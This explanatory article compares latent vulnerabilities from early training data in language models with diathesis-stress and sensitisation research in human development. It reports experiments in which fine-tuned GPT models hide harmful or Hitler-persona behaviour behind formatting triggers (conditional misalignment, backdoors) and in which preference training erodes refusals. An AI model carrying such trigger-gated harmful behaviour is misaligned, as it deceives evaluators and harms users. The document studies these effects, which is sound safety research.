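# Can early training data leave latent vulnerabilities in AI models that appear only under later stress?

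## How language models are trained and what the question asks

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% ordinary helpful conversation and 20% programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. On a standard set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or deceptive answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when an added instruction asked for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the flawed code.

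A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in successive rounds of training on different data. A latent vulnerability is a difference left in a model by early data that ordinary tests miss but that shows up as failure after some later change. Developmental psychopathology has a similar idea about people, in which a predisposition (a diathesis) leads to disorder only, or mainly, under stress. For a model, "stress" means a later change in its inputs or weights that tests it, and does not imply distress.

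### The stages of training

Most companies keep their training data private, so the clearest view of the training stages comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and saved copies of the models from every stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. The model starts with random weights. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text but also a large collection of academic papers.

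Midtraining keeps the same prediction task but changes the data. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, including instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. It was then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents so that it could handle long inputs. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with a dataset smaller than the pretraining dataset and larger than the post-training one.

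The learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, also changes at this point. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the rate falling rapidly from its pretraining level to almost zero, while other developers first raise it again. This matters for arguments about timing because the same document can move the weights by different amounts depending on when it appears in training.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to sample requests. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 45 billion tokens of such examples, and the 7-billion-weight version for ordinary chat trained on 3.4 billion. Much of a model's explicit safety training happens at this stage. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their models on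 a mixture derived from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. It held 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. Olmo 3 is trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the model saved before this stage. The versions of Olmo 3 used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs. For the reasoning models, the developers made the pairs without human judges, taking the better response from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model.

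In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying supplied responses. It writes several answers to each prompt (eight in Olmo 3), and a checker scores each one, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running a program against test cases. Each answer's advantage is A = r − mean(r), where r is its score and the mean covers all the answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models used about 105,000 prompts, and its chat model used about 172,000.

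The data is split very unevenly between training stages, though the split varies more between projects than the usual summary, "pretraining is nearly everything", suggests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, and a matching breakdown for Olmo 3. Midtraining here includes the long-document phase.

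| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion tokens (97%) | 150 billion (2.4%) | 45 billion (0.7%) |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 37.5 billion (0.3%) |
| Tice and colleagues' 6.9B models | 500 billion (90%) | 50 billion (9%) | about 4 billion, plus 270,000 preference pairs (0.7%) |

Post-training can take a much larger share of the effort than of the data. It supplied under 1% of the tokens for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 but took about 9 of the project's 56 days, partly because the developers ran each stage several times to tune it. Later training can be much more extensive for commercial models. Cursor's *Composer* page reports that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, a coding model that the company built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. In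 such a case, a trace of early data would have to survive a large amount of later training.

### What each stage changes in the weights

Pretraining moves every weight away from its random starting value. Later stages then adjust the weights to very different degrees. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after particular stages and counted the weights whose stored value did not change. Supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. In Klear-Reasoner-8B, which went through both stages, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% of the weights unchanged and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5% unchanged.

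*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported the contrast and also found it in preference training. As few as 5% of the weights changed.

These counts can miss small changes because developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's own size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes most of the apparent lack of change to this rounding, combined with the small learning rates that keep reinforcement learning stable. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3 used a learning rate 50 times smaller in reinforcement learning and about 600 times smaller in preference training.

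When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights began to change. They still think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes fell in much the same regions of a given model whatever the data or the algorithm. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of weights that change also grows as reinforcement learning continues.

The last stages of training often leave most of a model's weights unchanged, so it is plausible that early data leave traces in a finished assistant. This is far from proof, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning while changing a minority of its weights, and counting the changed weights doesn't show which behaviours remain.

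### Distribution shift, triggers and backdoors

A model in use receives inputs that differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. It can be slight (a new slang word) or large (a language that barely appeared in training). A trigger is a specific feature of the input that switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger.

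Dubiński and colleagues revisit an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the answer for favourite composer was Wagner. All 90 questions carried the same unusual instruction about how to format the answer. The fine-tuned model ordinarily called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When the formatting instruction was present, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and also gave harmful answers on other subjects. In this experiment, the formatting instruction is the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the backdoor.

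A trigger can be familiar to the model. The odd formatting instruction was in the training data, but the people testing the model are unlikely to think of it. The same is true of the Python-string format in the insecure-code case, though nobody intended to build a backdoor there. Researchers call this kind of accidental backdoor conditional misalignment.

Further training can also put stress on a model by changing its weights. Both kinds of stress matter in practice because developers judge models by tests before deployment and often keep training them afterwards. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* cites the safety report's finding that pre-deployment tests do not always predict real-world behaviour. Cursor describes training its coding model after release by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions, turning them into reward signals,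 and producing a new version every five hours.

### Three claims, and a stronger fourth

The idea that early data can leave a latent vulnerability combines three claims: early exposure leaves a lasting difference in the model, ordinary tests miss that difference, and later stress turns it into failure. Each can be true while another is false, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for all.

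Early training data can have an effect that lasts through later training without being hidden. Tice and colleagues pretrained models from scratch and gave one of them synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of that model's data. All the models then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the model without them. This lasting effect was beneficial and immediately visible in an ordinary test.

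Whether a difference is hidden depends on which tests people run, and better tests can reveal it without any change to the model. The fine-tuned GPT-4o looked sound on eight open-ended questions, but it would have looked unsound if testers had added the Python-string instruction to those same questions.

A hidden difference can also stay harmless indefinitely if nothing the model later encounters triggers it. Researchers can also wrongly blame early data for a failure that any model would have shown under the same pressure. Ruling that out requires a comparison model that was not trained on that data. GPT-4o as OpenAI released it gave no harmful answers under the Python-string instruction, which is good evidence that the format alone does not cause them and that training on the insecure code was needed.

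The fourth claim is that the same data would have had less effect if it had come later. The other three claims could be true without this one. Harmful examples might leave a lasting, hidden and dangerous trace whenever they appear in training, and developers would then have reason to worry about bad data whether it came early or late. Later examples could even have more effect, because less training follows to dilute them. The one relevant result from Tice and colleagues is some evidence against a strong form of the claim. When they added documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training before post-training, they still obtained most of the benefit. However, those documents were helpful data, and harmful data could behave differently.

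"Early" can be meant in an absolute or a relative sense. In the absolute sense, it means early in pretraining, when the weights are still close to random and the model has little for new data to build on. In the relative sense, it means before some later phase of training, which starts from the weights that the earlier phase produced. The analogy with childhood depends on the absolute sense, but most experiments test only the relative one.

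Cost is a large part of the reason. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, and a proper test of timing needs several runs that differ only in when the data appear. Fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand examples is far cheaper, and OpenAI sells it as a service. Even the main comparison in *Alignment Pretraining* does not isolate the opening phase, because the added documents appeared throughout both pretraining and midtraining.

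A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is typical of those in which "early" is relative. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. With the Python-string instruction, it gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for the released model. The insecure code came before the helpful conversation but after all of OpenAI's own training, so the result bears on whether a later stage erases an earlier one. It leaves open whether a model is easier to influence at the start of training.

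## Diathesis, stress and sensitisation in developmental psychopathology

Developmental psychopathology is the study of how mental disorders arise over a lifetime. Researchers in the field have proposed several ways an early experience and a later stress could combine to produce a disorder, and only some involve a hidden weakness.

### Diathesis-stress and its rivals

In the diathesis-stress model, the predisposition can be biological, cognitive or a matter of personality, as Ćavar Mišković, Ribar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stress and Internalizing Problems in Adolescents*. A person may have inherited it, so the model does not require early harm.

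In the threshold form of the model, disorder appears when predisposition (D) plus stress (S) exceeds a threshold (T). Suppose T is 5. Someone with D = 3 stays well in a quiet year. Under a stress of 4, someone with D = 0 also stays well, but the person with D = 3 reaches 7 and becomes ill, even though stress adds the same amount to everyone's total.

In the interaction form, the predisposition changes how much harm each unit of stress does:

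symptoms = a + bD + cS + dDS

Each extra unit of stress adds c + dD to a person's symptoms, so when d is above zero, stress does more harm to people with a larger predisposition. A graded symptom score can in principle distinguish the two forms, but a yes-or-no diagnosis cannot, because both forms produce illness mainly in predisposed people under stress. A pass-or-fail safety test of a language model has the same limitation.

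Stress sensitisation is a narrower idea, in which early adversity itself creates the predisposition. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, treat it as one case of diathesis-stress. This version is closest to the question about training data because the early exposure makes later stress more harmful. Some researchers also use the term when repeated stress gradually lowers the threshold for another episode of illness. For example, a person whose first depression followed a major loss may have another after a minor setback.

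Other mechanisms can produce similar data. Under simple accumulation, early adversity and later stress each do a fixed amount of harm, and the harm adds up. Under stress generation, troubled people help cause further stressful events, for example by getting into conflicts, so they experience more stress without being more sensitive to it. Under differential susceptibility, some people respond more strongly to their surroundings in general, so they suffer more in bad conditions and benefit more from good ones.

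The table gives invented symptom scores for people with and without early adversity. Stress generation has no row because it changes how many people end up under high stress without changing the scores.

| Account | No adversity, low stress | No adversity, high stress | Adversity, low stress | Adversity, high stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stress sensitisation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
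| Differential susceptibility | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Under accumulation, an ordinary check-up would show the harm even when stress is low. Under sensitisation, people with and without early adversity look alike until stress arrives. Under differential susceptibility, people with early adversity look healthier than everyone else in good conditions, so a test run only in those conditions would make them seem less vulnerable than they are. Real cases fit the table less neatly, because sensitisation can also occur in people who already have visible problems. Evidence of sensitisation is therefore not automatically evidence of a hidden vulnerability.

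### The theory of latent vulnerability

*Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry* (McCrory, Gerin and Viding, 2017) sets out a theory of why a child could look well and still carry a raised risk. Eamon McCrory and Essi Viding, the University College London psychologists behind the theory, propose that a child's brain adjusts to neglect or abuse in ways that are often useful in that environment but cause problems in ordinary surroundings. For example, a child in a violent home may benefit from noticing anger quickly. At school, the same watchfulness distracts the child from other things and discourages exploration.

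On this account, a sign of latent vulnerability differs from an early symptom. A weak response to rewards, for example, may make depression more likely without being a symptom of it. McCrory and colleagues expect such signs to appear in how whole brain systems function, such as those that handle threat or reward. The signs should be present before a disorder begins and help predict who will develop one. The vulnerability can last for years without causing illness, and it may never cause any if the person has enough support or avoids further stress.

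Much of the evidence comes from brain scans. In one study that McCrory and colleagues review, 20 children with a history of maltreatment showed more activity than 23 other children in the amygdala, a brain structure involved in detecting danger, when they looked at angry faces. In another, 18 maltreated children showed less activity than 19 others in several brain regions while they waited for a reward. Researchers have also scanned healthy adults and adolescents before a stressful experience, such as deployment to a war zone, and found that amygdala activity helped predict who later developed symptoms.

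These findings fit the theory, but they come from different groups of people. McCrory and colleagues can only suggest that some of the adults with strong amygdala responses had been maltreated as children. The comparisons of children also leave the "useful adaptation" part of the theory largely untested, since a scan can show that a brain responds differently without showing that the difference ever helped.

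Language models offer a loose parallel. What they learn in pretraining was generally useful for predicting the training text, but only experiments can show whether any of it becomes harmful on different inputs.

### The Bucharest trial

Neglected children often differ from other children in many other ways, which makes it hard to tell what the neglect caused. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is unusual because it assigned institutionalised children to foster care at random. Researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions in Bucharest. They drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster families trained by the project and who would receive usual care, which for most meant staying in an institution for the next few years. They also recruited 72 children of the same age who had never lived in an institution.

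At age 12, 50 children in the foster-care group, 48 in the usual-care group and 44 who had never lived in an institution reported which of up to 30 stressful events had happened to them or their families in the past year. Four years later, caregivers and teachers rated the children's externalising problems, such as aggression, defiance and rule-breaking. Wade and colleagues had both the reports and the ratings for 48, 47 and 39 children, respectively.

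They then estimated how much externalising problems at age 16 rose with each additional event at age 12, adjusting for sex and for externalising problems at age 12. The scale has a standard deviation of about 1. The table gives these slopes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Events counted | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.18 (0.01 to 0.36) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.12) | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) |
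| Outside the child's control | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.54) | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.23) |
| Partly within the child's control | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.40) | −0.02 (−0.22 to 0.18) | 0.13 (−0.09 to 0.35) |

Events outside the child's control, such as a death in the family, are more informative because a troubled child does not cause them.

Wade and colleagues concluded that prolonged neglect had sensitised children to later stress and that foster care had protected them. The slopes are consistent with this, but the main argument relies on the slope being significant in the usual-care group and non-significant in the foster-care group. A slope can be non-significant because the true slope is zero or because the estimate is imprecise, so showing that the two slopes differ requires a direct test of the difference between them.

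A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 0.16 for all events (95% interval about −0.04 to 0.36), so chance could explain it. For events outside the child's control, the difference is 0.27 (about 0 to 0.54), which is borderline.

The problem is clearer in the comparison with children who had never lived in an institution. When Wade and colleagues combined the usual-care and foster-care groups, the slope for all events was 0.11 and significant. In the never-institutionalised children it was 0.07 and not significant. These slopes are close, and in standardised units the slope was slightly larger in the never-institutionalised children (0.24 against 0.21). Only one slope was significant probably because the sample included 95 children with a history of institutional care and only 39 without one.

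In a further analysis of the 95 children who had lived in institutions, Wade and colleagues tested directly whether the slope increased with the share of life spent there. The evidence was weak for all events (p = 0.08) and stronger for events outside the child's control (p = 0.01). Each additional percentage point of life spent in an institution added about 0.006 to the slope, so a child who had spent half their life there would have a slope about 0.3 higher than a child who had spent almost none.

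This is the trial's best evidence of sensitisation, but it lacks part of the benefit of random assignment, because many children in usual care left the institutions at some point and the assignment did not determine when. The measure of time in institutions also runs to age 16, so it includes time after the stressful events.

Random assignment is also limited here because it determined only who received foster care. Every child in both groups had already suffered some neglect, and later events were not assigned. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence for the protective effect of better care than for a lasting sensitivity caused by the earliest neglect.

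Stress generation doesn't seem to explain the result. Children in usual care reported more stressful events than the other groups, but Wade and colleagues found only weak evidence that this accounted for their later problems. They also found no sensitisation for internalising problems, such as depression and anxiety, or for a general measure of mental ill health. Most earlier research on sensitisation concerned depression and anxiety, so the trial does not confirm that work.

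Foster care in the trial also had a delayed effect. It had no detectable effect on externalising problems when the children were four and a half, but by preadolescence the foster-care group had fewer such problems than the usual-care group. However, ordinary assessments could already detect this difference at about the time researchers measured the stressful events.

### Evidence from surveys and adoptees

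Evidence from outside the trial is mixed. The largest study in favour of sensitisation is McLaughlin and colleagues' 2010 analysis of a survey of 34,653 American adults. According to the summary in *The impact of parent-child relationship on adolescent social adjustment following childhood abuse*, recent stressful events were more strongly linked to depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder among adults with a history of childhood adversity than among those without.

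Albott, Forbes and Anker (2018), in *Association of Childhood Adversity With Differential Susceptibility of Transdiagnostic Psychopathology*, analysed 34,458 of the same people, so their result is not independent confirmation, but it does give the size of the effect. One standard deviation more life stress went with 0.27 standard deviations more distress (depression and generalised anxiety) among people who recalled at least three kinds of childhood adversity, compared with 0.15 among those who recalled none. The gap was similar for externalising problems (0.23 compared with 0.12).

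With such a large sample, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the terms in each model accounted for only 0.3% to 0.5% of the variation in mental health. Participants also reported their childhood adversity from memory as adults, which can introduce bias.

Albott and colleagues interpret the pattern as differential susceptibility, because people with the most adversity also improved the most when stress fell sharply. The evidence for that part is thin. People with high adversity had better predicted mental health than people with none only after very large falls in stress, which at most 1.2% of the sample experienced. For almost everyone else, the data look like ordinary sensitisation.

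A group of adoptees is the closest human example of a late-appearing effect. Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, studied 170 people adopted by British families, 124 of them from Romanian institutions. Earlier research on this group had found few emotional problems in childhood and early adolescence, even after long deprivation. Depression and anxiety then rose steeply as the adoptees became adults.

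Rizeq and colleagues tested whether stressful events reported at 15 had contributed to this rise. People who had spent more than six months in an institution were no more sensitive than the others to events outside their control (p = 0.86) or partly within it (p = 0.20). They were more sensitive to trouble with peers (p = 0.03). If the three tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

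The late rise may also have a different explanation. Rizeq and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that linked it to neurodevelopmental problems that began in childhood, followed by unemployment and difficulties with friends in early adulthood. If that is right, the early harm was visible in another form long before it affected the adoptees' mood.

Several smaller or less direct studies have found no sensitisation. *Exploring the stress sensitization theory with temperamentally inhibited children* (Brown, Bennet and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 400 shy and fearful Australian children. Early trauma and recent stress were each associated with slightly more anxiety, but children with both did not have especially severe problems, which is consistent with the two effects simply adding together. However, only 29 of the children had experienced early trauma, so the study could easily have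 missed a moderate interaction.

*Lifetime stressor exposure, executive functioning, and internalizing symptoms during emerging adulthood* also reports no interaction between childhood and adult adversity. Ćavar Mišković and colleagues found no support for sensitisation in 1,618 Croatian students over about a year. However, they did not measure early adversity, so their result provides little evidence about whether early adversity makes later stress more harmful.

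### Two-hit experiments in mice

Animal researchers can control both the early stress and the later one, in what they call a two-hit experiment. Catherine Peña and colleagues published the best-known example in *Science* in 2017. They stressed mouse pups between days 10 and 20 after birth by separating them from their mothers for several hours a day and removing most of their nesting material. Once the mice were adults, the researchers exposed some of them to social defeat, ten days of short daily attacks by an aggressive mouse.

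According to Mount Sinai's *Early Stress Exposure Confers Lifelong Vulnerability*, all the mice behaved normally before they were stressed as adults. Afterwards, those that had also been stressed early in life were more likely to avoid other mice and show other depression-like behaviour. This matches the sensitisation row of the first table, where ordinary tests show no difference until the second stress.

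The researchers traced the effect to OTX2, a protein that controls the activity of other genes during development. Early stress lowered its level in the ventral tegmental area, a brain region involved in reward. The level had recovered by adulthood, but many of the changes in the activity of other genes remained. Lowering OTX2 in young mice was enough to make them more susceptible to adult stress, and raising it in young mice cancelled the effect of early stress. Changing the level in adulthood altered susceptibility only briefly.

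The change in OTX2 had therefore disappeared by adulthood, but its effects persisted. Measuring only OTX2 in the adult mice would have revealed nothing wrong. Researchers could similarly miss the lasting effects of early data in a language model if they looked only for the most obvious trace.

Later results from the same researchers are less clear-cut. *Environmental Programming of Susceptibility and Resilience to Stress in Adulthood* (Peña, Nestler and Bagot, 2019) compared nine early treatments in male mice. Stress on days 10 to 20 met the researchers' criteria for increased susceptibility, but the same kind of stress on days 2 to 12 did not. They interpret this as evidence of a sensitive period, when the same experience has a larger or more lasting effect.

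Their criteria share a weakness with the main analysis in the Bucharest trial. For each early treatment, they compared treated mice that were later defeated with treated mice that were not, and then compared defeated mice with and without the treatment. These separate comparisons do not test whether early stress changed the effect of defeat, and the paper reports no significant interaction for the day 10 to 20 group. Defeated mice in this group spent less time near an unfamiliar mouse than undefeated mice in the same group (p = 0.031). The difference from defeated mice with a normal early life was not significant (p = 0.063), although the day 10 to 20 mice showed a weaker preference for sugar water (p = 0.040).

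The researchers expected five minutes of daily restraint for four weeks to make young mice more resilient, but it made them more susceptible, and here two of the tests did show a significant interaction. Five days of inescapable swimming unexpectedly gave partial protection. These results count against simple accumulation, in which any early stress should worsen the effects of later stress.

*Early life stress alters transcriptomic patterning across reward circuitry* (Peña, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct test in female mice, using an adult stress chosen to be too mild to change behaviour on its own. Mice exposed to both early-life and adult stress took longer to start eating in an unfamiliar place, and the interaction between the two was significant (p = 0.004). A combined score for depression-like behaviour was also higher after both stresses than after adult stress alone,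 but that difference did not appear in a second group of females. OTX2 did not seem to play the same role in females as in males.

In the same study, researchers looked for "primed" genes, whose activity was unusual in mice that had experienced both stresses but mostly normal in mice that had experienced only one. A measurement before the adult stress would therefore have missed them. The researchers used a lenient statistical cut-off that did not correct for the thousands of genes they tested. Males and females shared only 11 primed genes across the three brain regions.

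Changes in how cells package their DNA could explain this kind of priming. *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress* describes chemical marks that keep a stretch of DNA accessible, so that nearby genes respond faster or more strongly to later stress. *Altered Postnatal Chromatin Development in the Nucleus Accumbens Primes Enduring Stress Sensitivity* (Rashford, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such mark remains unusually common after early stress in the nucleus accumbens, another reward region. This is a plausible physical basis for a latent vulnerability, in which a system's current activity looks normal but its response to a future event has changed.

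### The serotonin-transporter gene

One of the field's most famous findings, a diathesis-stress interaction, later proved unreliable. The serotonin transporter is a protein that takes up the signalling chemical serotonin after nerve cells release it. Part of its gene comes in a short and a long version. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among 847 young adults from Dunedin, New Zealand, stressful life events were more strongly linked to depression in people with at least one short version than in people with two long ones. The gene alone made little difference, so this looked like a clear case of stress revealing a predisposition.

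Dozens of follow-up studies gave conflicting results, and so did attempts to combine them. In 2009, Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants and found that stressful events predicted depression but the gene did not, alone or together with stress. Two years later, Katja Karg and colleagues included 54 studies and concluded that the gene and stress did interact. Much of the disagreement was about which studies to include.

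Robert Culverhouse and colleagues then organised a collaboration that published its analysis plan in advance and applied it to 31 data sets covering 38,802 people. In 2018, they reported no strong interaction and concluded that any real one must be modest and limited to particular situations. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues examined 18 genes that researchers had often linked to depression, including this one, in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the 18 to depression, either alone or in combination with stress.

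Small samples partly explain why the original finding misled so many people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so estimating it takes far more data than estimating a simple effect of similar size. Researchers could also count stress, measure depression and group the gene's versions in several ways, and each choice gave them another chance of a significant result. They have even more freedom with language models, because trying one more prompt as the "stress" takes almost no effort.

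*Variability in the Effect of 5-HTTLPR on Depression* shows that vulnerability to stress can depend on several conditions. In this European sample, the gene interacted with recent stressful events but not with childhood maltreatment, unlike in some earlier work. Childhood adversity seemed to sensitise people aged 30 or under to recent events, but not older people.

Research on early deprivation has a similar pattern. In Bucharest, sensitisation appeared for externalising problems after events outside the child's control. Among the adoptees, events of that kind made no difference to emotional problems, and sensitisation appeared only for trouble with peers. Both effects could be real, since the studies measured different outcomes at different ages. But because each study found sensitisation under a different condition, researchers should specify the condition in advance in the next study.

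## What would count as a latent vulnerability in a model

To test for a latent vulnerability, researchers need models trained with and without the early exposure, and they need to measure how often each group fails with and without the later stress. Let F be the failure rate, E the exposure and S the stress, so that F(E, no S) is the failure rate of exposed models when there is no stress. The vulnerability is latent if the two groups look alike before the stress:

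F(E, no S) ≈ F(no E, no S)

It is a vulnerability if stress then does more harm to the exposed models:

[F(E, S) − F(E, no S)] − [F(no E, S) − F(no E, no S)] > 0

Each bracket gives the rise in failures under stress for one group. The difference between the brackets is the interaction, the same quantity as d in the formula for human symptoms.

The insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o fits this pattern, with the Python-string instruction as the stress and an interaction of more than 21.9 percentage points.

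A sensitive period also requires the interaction to be larger when the exposure comes early than when the same amount of the same data comes late, with the same later training in both cases. Keeping the later training the same is hard because, in a run of fixed length, more training follows early data than late data. A weak early effect may therefore only mean that later training had more time to erase it. Researchers could extend the late-exposure runs to match, but those models would then see more data in total.

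In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report the closest published version of the test. They copied one partly trained model, OLMo-2-1B, and continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got "safety text", made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, these two models scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

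The stress was ordinary preference training, again identical for both models. It lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text model and by 24.0 points in the safety-text model, an interaction of 8.2 points. The safety text reduced the drop only when it came last, the opposite of what we would expect from a childhood-like sensitive period.

### The scale problem

The table gives invented failure rates for a case that is harder to interpret.

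| Models | No stress | Under stress | Rise in points | Rise as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| Exposed | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |

Stress raises the exposed models' failure rate by 8 points and the other models' by 4, so the interaction is 4 points. But both rates rise fivefold, and the exposed models fail twice as often as the others with or without stress, so the exposure may not have changed their response to stress.

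Statisticians call an interaction removable if a change of scale makes it disappear. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from lung cancer. Compared with non-smokers who had not worked with asbestos, the risk was 10.2 times as high for non-smokers who had, 21.7 times for smokers who had not, and 43.1 times for smokers who had. If the two effects added, the last figure would be 30.9, and if they multiplied, it would be 221.3. Asbestos and smoking therefore look roughly independent on the additive scale and seem to weaken each other's effects on the multiplicative scale.

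Changing the scale can even reverse the conclusion. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list stress-vulnerability models among the theories with this problem. In their simulated data, a mentoring programme cuts the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The programme helps on-site workers more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but helps remote workers more in proportion (a 76% reduction against 30%).

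What counts as "no interaction" also depends on the statistical model. In *The Problem with Interactions*, Grossmann (2025) fixes three of the four rates in a two-by-two experiment at 60%, 30% and 80%. With no interaction, the remaining rate would be 50%, 40%, 53.3% or 52.5%, depending on which of four common models is used.

The choice of scale affects results in real data too. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found 188 significant interactions between sex and genetic scores across 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Taking the logarithm of the trait removed 23% of them, and trying a wider family of transformations removed 46%. The interaction for height disappeared on the logarithmic scale, but those for testosterone mostly remained on every scale tested.

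The problem would disappear if both groups had exactly the same failure rate before the stress, because they would then also have the same value on any scale that keeps the rates in order. The sign of the interaction would depend only on which group fails more under stress. But researchers can only establish that two rates are close. Suppose the true rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, and stress multiplies both by 50. The groups end at 5% and 10%, which looks like a latent vulnerability even though stress had the same proportional effect on both.

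The two real experiments are less open to this objection. The safety-text model began with no more refusals than the web-text model and ended with more, so no change of scale would remove the interaction. A change of scale would not remove it for GPT-4o either, because the released model's rate did not rise at all.

The best scale depends on the purpose. Johnson, Charman and colleagues (2021), in *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, recommend using differences in absolute rates for public health, and a multiplicative scale to study a mechanism in which early risk creates a vulnerable group that later factors act on. A company deciding whether to release a model similarly needs to know how many extra failures to expect. A researcher asking whether early data changed the model's sensitivity should also check the ratios, and choose the main scale before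 seeing the results.

Studies that test many levels of exposure can also find a false interaction between exposure and stress if their statistical models assume straight-line effects. *Interacting With Curves* warns that, in realistic situations, this can happen every time. Comparing just two levels of exposure and two of stress avoids that assumption.

### Why a rate near zero may reflect a weak test

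A failure rate near zero is weak evidence of latency if the test was too small. A model that gives no harmful answers in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of about 3%. In the invented example, researchers would need about 2,300 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 2%. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore not enough to show that the groups behave alike. Researchers should say in advance how large a gap they would tolerate and show that the real gap is smaller.

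A test can also miss a vulnerability if its prompts leave too little room for a harmful answer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers and tested them on 240 prompts from 29 subject areas. Another model rated how much room each prompt left for an answer that was harmful but still made sense. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves very little. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts with higher ratings.

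They also found that harmful behaviour spread more readily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may therefore look much safer if testers ask it only to summarise financial documents. A fairer test of latency would use prompts on which known bad models often fail.

A pass-or-fail score can hide a difference between two models, even with a good set of prompts. Both may refuse a request when one is much closer to complying. Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities can measure how likely each answer is, instead of recording only the answer it gives. This could reveal a difference before any stress, in which case the vulnerability was latent only in the sense that the pass-or-fail test missed it.

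### Failures that look similar

Models make ordinary errors on unfamiliar inputs whether or not they were exposed to the early data. If every model trained mainly on English gives poor answers in Welsh, that failure is not evidence of a vulnerability left by a particular set of early documents.

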